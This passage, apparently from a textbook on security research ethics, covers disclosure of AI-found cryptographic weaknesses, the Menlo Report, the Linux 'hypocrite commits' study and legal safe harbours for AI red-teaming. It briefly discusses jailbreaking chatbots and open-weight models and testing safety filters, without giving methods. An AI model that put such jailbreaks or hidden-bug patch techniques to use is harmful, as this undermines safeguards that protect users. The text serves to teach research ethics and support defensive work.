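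AI research contains both kinds of case. If a researcher finds a jailbreak for a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, the maker can block it for everybody at once, with no patch gap and possibly without publishing anything. If the jailbreak works on a model with open weights, nobody can fix the copies already downloaded. And if a researcher invents a better way to imitate a person's voice, the weakness is in the listener. Banks can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but grandparents will still trust a voice that sounds like a grandchild. A 90-day wait would give defenders little protection in the last two cases, because no fix would follow.

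### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Governments and companies have spent years replacing encryption methods such as RSA and elliptic curves with *post-quantum* cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, but most of the internet still uses the older methods. A browser can install an update overnight, but a bank may have to change thousands of systems, some of them belonging to other companies.

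Anthropic's disclosure choices varied from one cryptographic attack to another. It published its attack on HAWK in July, when no production systems depended on the scheme. On 30 November it published a quantum attack on problems about certain structured lattices, which are grids with extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. Some of the new post-quantum methods rely on lattices of this kind.

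Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that an attacker would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten the systems now in use. She adds that the result doesn't improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes or weaken schemes that use unstructured lattices. Yael Tauman Kalai, also of MIT, likewise said that it would not threaten today's encryption, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing the result was a fairly easy decision because no criminal can carry out the attack, and cryptographers have time to check it and choose larger keys if needed.

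On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

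The public already had clues about this from vague posts by employees and from researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures by AI companies, called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight large technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

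Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the alarm by writing that his company had been briefed, that the matter was urgent and that he couldn't yet give the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

### Withholding a result and pausing the research

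On 3 December the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had gone further and asked the companies to pause their research on cryptography. The agency had reportedly also asked them to limit any later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account three days later. It reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. It also reported that the government had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The NSA then disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).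 The joint statement of 5 December mentions neither a request nor a pause.

Goldwasser had published her article the day before that statement, and the companies cited it. She welcomed coordination with the security agencies and thought responsible disclosure was essential for any discovery that threatened systems in use. But she distinguished caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, so a pause by honest researchers would not prevent an adversary from making the same discovery. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

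Her argument is strong when others are likely to rediscover an attack, as seems to be the case here. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones. Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft. A spy can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out, and a finished attack is as hard to replace after a leak as a model's weights, because the company can't change the mathematics. A pause would reduce that risk, but defenders wouldn't know which systems were weakest or how much time they had, and it would help only if rivals were well behind.

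The case for withholding the method is stronger than the case for pausing. The PHP project couldn't release a fix without giving attackers a strong hint about the flaw. The replacement encryption already exists and rests on different mathematics, so neither a bank that installs it nor an attacker who studies it learns anything about the attack. The companies could therefore tell everyone to switch to it while keeping the method secret. Publishing the method now would mainly help people attack systems that still use the old encryption.

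The warning still reveals some information. If an AI agent can find a software flaw from a rumour alone, a public statement that widely used cryptography has weaknesses will at least encourage other well-equipped laboratories to look for them. A mathematical attack should be much harder to reconstruct than a missing check in a web server is to find, but Prince also told those laboratories roughly where to start.

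Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the companies' assurances. Cryptographers can read the lattice papers and judge their importance for themselves, but they have to trust the companies that the withheld weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The government could ask a few independent cryptographers to examine the findings under embargo and publish their opinion of the risk. A few more people might then leak the findings, but banks and hospitals would have a better reason to act than a fall in the price of Bitcoin.

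Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to new methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. VandeHei dates the private talks with the government to the summer of 2026. If other laboratories are about a year behind, they could find similar weaknesses just as the two companies finish, while slower organisations still depend on the old methods. Moving quickly won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, because he can keep them until he can read them.

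## The ethics and law of attack research

A researcher has to decide whether to build an attack and whom she may test it on before she decides when to publish it. The clinic's testers had their client's permission, while the Nijmegen group broke the Mifare travel card without being invited to.

### Arguments for building attacks

A common defence of uninvited attacks is that the flaw exists whether or not anyone studies it. Hall and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack somebody found. The Mifare card fits this argument, because its cipher was already weak when Philips began selling it.

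The argument fails when the researcher creates the flaw, as Karger and Schell did when they planted a trap door in Multics. A biologist who makes a virus more contagious has also made something new. Even when the flaw already existed, a working exploit may be new, and attackers can't use a weakness they don't know about.

Researchers also argue that defenders need to know about attacks. A company that relied on the original scores of the AI defences Nasr and colleagues broke would have been much less protected than it thought. Hall and colleagues add that a published attack teaches other designers what to avoid. But they say that describing an attack isn't enough, and that security researchers generally expect a paper to offer further insight, such as a repair.

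Knowing about an attack is less useful when no defence is available. Suppose the maker of a heart implant has gone out of business, nobody can update the implant's software, and engineers already know that such devices need better security. A new attack on the implant would teach defenders almost nothing they could use.

### Arguments against building them

A researcher who demonstrates a flaw may also create a tool for exploiting it. DeCSS, for example, let people who knew nothing about ciphers copy DVDs. The attack on HAWK posed little such risk because no systems relied on HAWK yet.

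Researchers who study attacks also train other people to carry them out. Kerckhoffs considered this a benefit, but he was writing for officers, who answered to their superiors. An online course on making viruses more contagious would teach strangers, few of whom could use the knowledge for defence.

Research can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Encore, a project that measured internet censorship, could make people's browsers contact banned websites without their knowledge. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) cites it as controversial because of the risk to users in countries with repressive governments. The team that recovered HAWK-256 keys on one server put no such people at risk.

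An attack is easiest to justify when the researcher tests it on her own equipment and someone can still fix the flaw.

### The Menlo Report's four principles

Medical researchers had written rules about consent and harm long before computer scientists did. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on people. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, applied all three to computer research and added a fourth, on law and the public interest. The last column of the table shows how each principle might apply to the test of the clinic's online records.

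| Principle | What it asks of researchers | In the clinic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent from subjects, and respect other people whom the work affects | The patients have not agreed to anything, so the testers stay out of real records |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh likely harms against likely benefits | The testers agree beforehand whom to call if the service crashes |
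| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly, and don't choose subjects for convenience | The testers don't practise on a smaller clinic that is less likely to notice |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for one's actions | The testers get written permission and record every attempt |

The main change in *The Menlo Report* was to widen the group of people researchers should protect. American ethics boards review research on "human subjects", meaning people a researcher deals with directly or whose private information she obtains. A researcher who attacks a server deals with a machine, so a board may decide it has nothing to review. Under the report, the test is instead whether the work could harm people, including those who merely depend on the machine.

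Consent is often impossible to get. Someone studying a network of hijacked home computers can't ask hundreds of thousands of owners for permission. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk to subjects is minimal, the waiver won't harm their rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and the researcher tells the subjects afterwards where appropriate. People who study crime often ask to skip telling the subjects too, because their work depends on deception.

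The report also warns that criminals may exploit a published flaw before anyone can fix it. It doesn't rank its principles, so it can't settle cases where respecting people's choices would leave them worse off.

### Judging by outcomes and judging by duties

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses three dilemmas to show why researchers disagree about such cases. Two widely used approaches to ethics lead to different answers in each dilemma. *Consequentialists* judge an action by its outcome and choose whatever leaves people best off overall. *Deontologists* ask what duties people owe one another and will not violate one person's rights to benefit others.

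| Dilemma | Judged by outcomes | Judged by duties |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair | Tell nobody | Tell the public |
| Thieves post a company's job applications online. Researchers could use them to test its hiring AI for bias, but the applicants want every copy deleted | Study the data | Don't study the data |
| A reviewer reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in her employer's product | Warn the employer | Keep the promise of confidentiality |

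The first dilemma resembles earlier work by Kohno, who helped to find real flaws in a wireless implant in 2008. In the invented case, researchers have found a flaw in an implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has closed, but patients still receive the implant. Nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and publishing it would teach engineers nothing new. The researchers must tell everyone or no one, because the secret would leak if they told all the relevant doctors.

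If the researchers publish, some patients will refuse the implant or have it removed. If 2% of 10,000 patients do this and each loses 10 years of life, the total loss is 2,000 years. Many others may live in fear, and nobody will be safer, because there was no danger of an attack. A consequentialist would therefore keep the flaw secret. Kohno and colleagues also assume that most patients would rather not know, so silence better satisfies their preferences. That assumption is hard to check, because asking the patients about this flaw would reveal it.

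A deontologist starts from the patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies. The patients can't make an informed decision if the researchers hide a fact about the implant, so the researchers must publish it, even if most patients would have preferred not to know.

A real flaw in a medical implant would create some risk of attack. Suppose a patient will live another 20 years with the implant and 10 without it, but if he keeps it, there is a probability p that an attacker will kill him soon. Keeping it gives him 20(1 − p) years on average, which is more than 10 if p is below 50%. Almost any patient should therefore keep the implant, but publishing the flaw might increase p.

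But a patient who knows about the flaw can do this calculation too. Much of the harm from publication would come from patients who misjudge the risk, and a doctor could prevent some of that harm by explaining the risk well. Kohno and colleagues suggest that regulators and doctors could word the announcement to avoid alarm. The risk of attack also complicates the deontologist's answer, because publication could affect patients' rights by leading to more attacks on them.

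Kohno and colleagues don't say which approach is right. They hope conference committee members who disagree about a paper will notice when they are using different approaches. They also warn researchers not to choose an approach because it justifies what they already want to do.

### Flawed code for Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent changes to the developers of Linux under false names. They wanted to know whether an attacker could add a vulnerability to an open-source program by hiding it in a small, helpful-looking fix. They called such changes "hypocrite commits".

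A statement from the conference that accepted their paper, IEEE S&P (2021), describes five changes sent from two anonymous email accounts. The researchers sent one by accident, and it was unrelated to the study. Another turned out to be a valid fix, which the developers accepted. The other three contained bugs, and the developers rejected them, though not necessarily because of the bugs.

The conference's reviewers ranked the paper in the top 5% of submissions. Only one reviewer mentioned a possible ethical problem, and nobody followed it up. Outsiders objected that November, after the researchers had posted a summary online. The conference then asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The conference kept the paper in its programme. It later acknowledged that researchers should consult a board before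 running an experiment, and concluded that the university's board had received too little detail.

The dispute grew in April 2021, when the same group sent Linux some poor-quality changes from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, thought these were another experiment. He banned the whole university from contributing and began removing its earlier work. Developers then reviewed 435 of the university's changes and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

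The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on retracting it. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". Pavel Machek, a Linux developer, pointed out that the deception took place in 2020, not 2021. He asked whether the Linux developers also owed an apology for saying that changes from the university's addresses were made in bad faith.

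IEEE S&P concluded that the study had broken the Menlo guidelines by violating the autonomy of people it affected who were not its direct subjects, and by taking unnecessary risks. The researchers could have learned at least as much from a controlled experiment on a simulated project. The conference also found that the evidence did not support the paper's main claims. Three buggy changes are a very small sample. Even if Linux's reviewers let through half of all such changes, they would stop all three one time in eight.

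Some people thought the outrage was overdone. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader pointed out that employers send their staff fake phishing emails without asking them first. Another reader replied that someone senior has authorised those emails, and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. One of the researchers who had first complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time is also a harm. At least one Linux developer had tried to mentor the fake contributor.

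The reply about phishing emails suggests how the study could have gone ahead. The researchers could have asked Linux's leaders for permission and given them a list of the flawed changes, so that the leaders could stop any that passed review. Similarly, the clinic's manager knew about the red team but the technical staff didn't. Linux's reviewers have no common employer to consent for them, so the leaders could have announced that a test would take place sometime that year and let reviewers opt out. Reviewers might have been a little more careful, but they wouldn't have known which changes were part of the test.

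The conference responded by creating an ethics committee that can reject a paper whatever its technical merit. Approval from a university board does not exempt a paper from this review.

### What researchers fear from the law

Approval from an ethics board doesn't make research legal either. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) observes that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that the board has dealt with it. *The Menlo Report* notes, for example, that privacy and trespass laws may still require consent even if a board waives it.

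For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about how these risks had affected them. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who had supported thousands of researchers between them.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that researchers most often named contract law as a risk. Terms of service can forbid people to study a product or publish what they find. Researchers next most often named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which now has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research. They also worried about defamation, Britain's Computer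 Misuse Act and fraud.

Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld results. Others kept the flaws they found to themselves, which made them targets for theft and bribery. *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the campaign group disclose.io, reports that three researchers were offered "life-changing money" for their collections and silence. One who turned down such an offer admitted they had thought hard about it. A law that discourages researchers from reporting flaws may therefore increase the supply of flaws for criminals to buy.

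Legal threats harmed researchers even when nobody carried them out. One researcher lost weight after receiving threats over work done in graduate school. Another spent many months in prison. A lawyer said that just appearing on a client's behalf often made a company back down. Researchers were less happy with their universities' lawyers, whose job is to protect the university.

The study can't show how common these problems are, because Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk. It may also miss the worst effects, since people who gave up security research early, or never started, are harder to find. But it provides good evidence of how the law deters people. It also weakens an assumption behind disclosure deadlines, that a researcher can safely approach the maker. Kohno and colleagues propose a variation in which the company will sue to prevent publication and won't fix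 the flaw. A private report would then leave users worse off than publication would.

Some of these laws are changing. *Above the Parapets* notes that the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, that the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against prosecuting good-faith researchers, and that Britain promised in late 2025 to revise its own act. Researchers told Park and Thomas that they weren't sure these improvements would last, because many depend on guidance a government can withdraw.

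### Permission to test AI models

Contracts matter even more for AI, because outsiders can reach most leading models only through an account. To test whether a chatbot will help with ransomware, a researcher has to ask it to, and that request may break the terms of service.

Account bans also stop honest testers, since testing a filter means sending requests that it should block. A criminal who loses an account can open another under a false name, but a researcher who does the same risks being accused of fraud.

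Software companies can partly address researchers' legal risk by offering a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) found that few hunters mentioned safe harbours when asked to list the benefits of bug bounties, but that hunters ranked them as fairly important. Eight hunters recalled legal action against hunters. Others thought safe harbours unnecessary, for example because the law already protected hunters.

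In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people doing good-faith safety research. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, under which companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts. This is harder to provide because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, so they suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies.

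*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up with many of the same contributors, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard form, and companies would run reporting programmes with safe harbours. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern, because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's, where the researcher may have no contact.

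OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for certain jailbreaks, which give the people in their programmes permission to look for them. But OpenAI's biology programme is private, and a bounty for biological or hacking jailbreaks doesn't cover someone who wants to test a model for racial bias. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Each company still chooses whether to offer a safe harbour and what it covers, and it doesn't bind prosecutors.

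### Ability without professional training

A conference can enforce ethical rules because researchers want to publish there, and a safe harbour appeals to people who want to stay within the law. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) is about people who may have neither motive. Schneier argues that for most of history only skilled people could do skilled work. Computers began to change this when experienced hackers wrote tools that beginners could use without understanding them, and AI is now changing it much faster.

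Schneier thinks doctors rarely poison people because the long training that teaches them how also gives them a moral code. Someone who gets the same ability from an AI model hasn't had that training and doesn't belong to a profession that could expel him. Schneier doesn't expect safeguards to solve this in the long run, because people will pass around open models that have none. He also rejects building models without the dangerous knowledge, since doctors must know how poisons work to treat poisoning.

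Schneier goes too far in saying that smaller open models are as good as the leading ones. In later tests, even the best open models were some months behind in hacking. But that lag mostly delays when his argument applies.

A reader of the essay suggested another reason why murderous doctors are rare. Medical school takes many years, and teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous, so training may screen people as well as improve them. The difference matters to a company deciding who can use its strongest models. If training improves people, a course in professional ethics might make new users safer. If it mainly screens them, a short course would achieve little, and the company should concentrate on checking who its users are.

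The number of unskilled attackers matters when a defence sometimes fails, as with a filter that stops 99% of attempts or a clinic whose clerks usually recognise a fake login page. Another reader argued that the number doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one unskilled attacker will stop them all. That is true when the owner has fixed the flaw being attacked. As more people gain the ability to attack, owners have more reason to replace defences that usually work with ones that don't depend on luck.

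Not everyone outside the profession is malicious, though. The journalist who found a flaw in a WordPress add-on reported it. Other beginners may not know that they should tell the maker first, or that testing a stranger's website can be a crime. An AI model that helps someone find a flaw could explain both points and draft the report. Criminals would ignore the advice, but it would reach honest beginners who have never heard of an ethics board.
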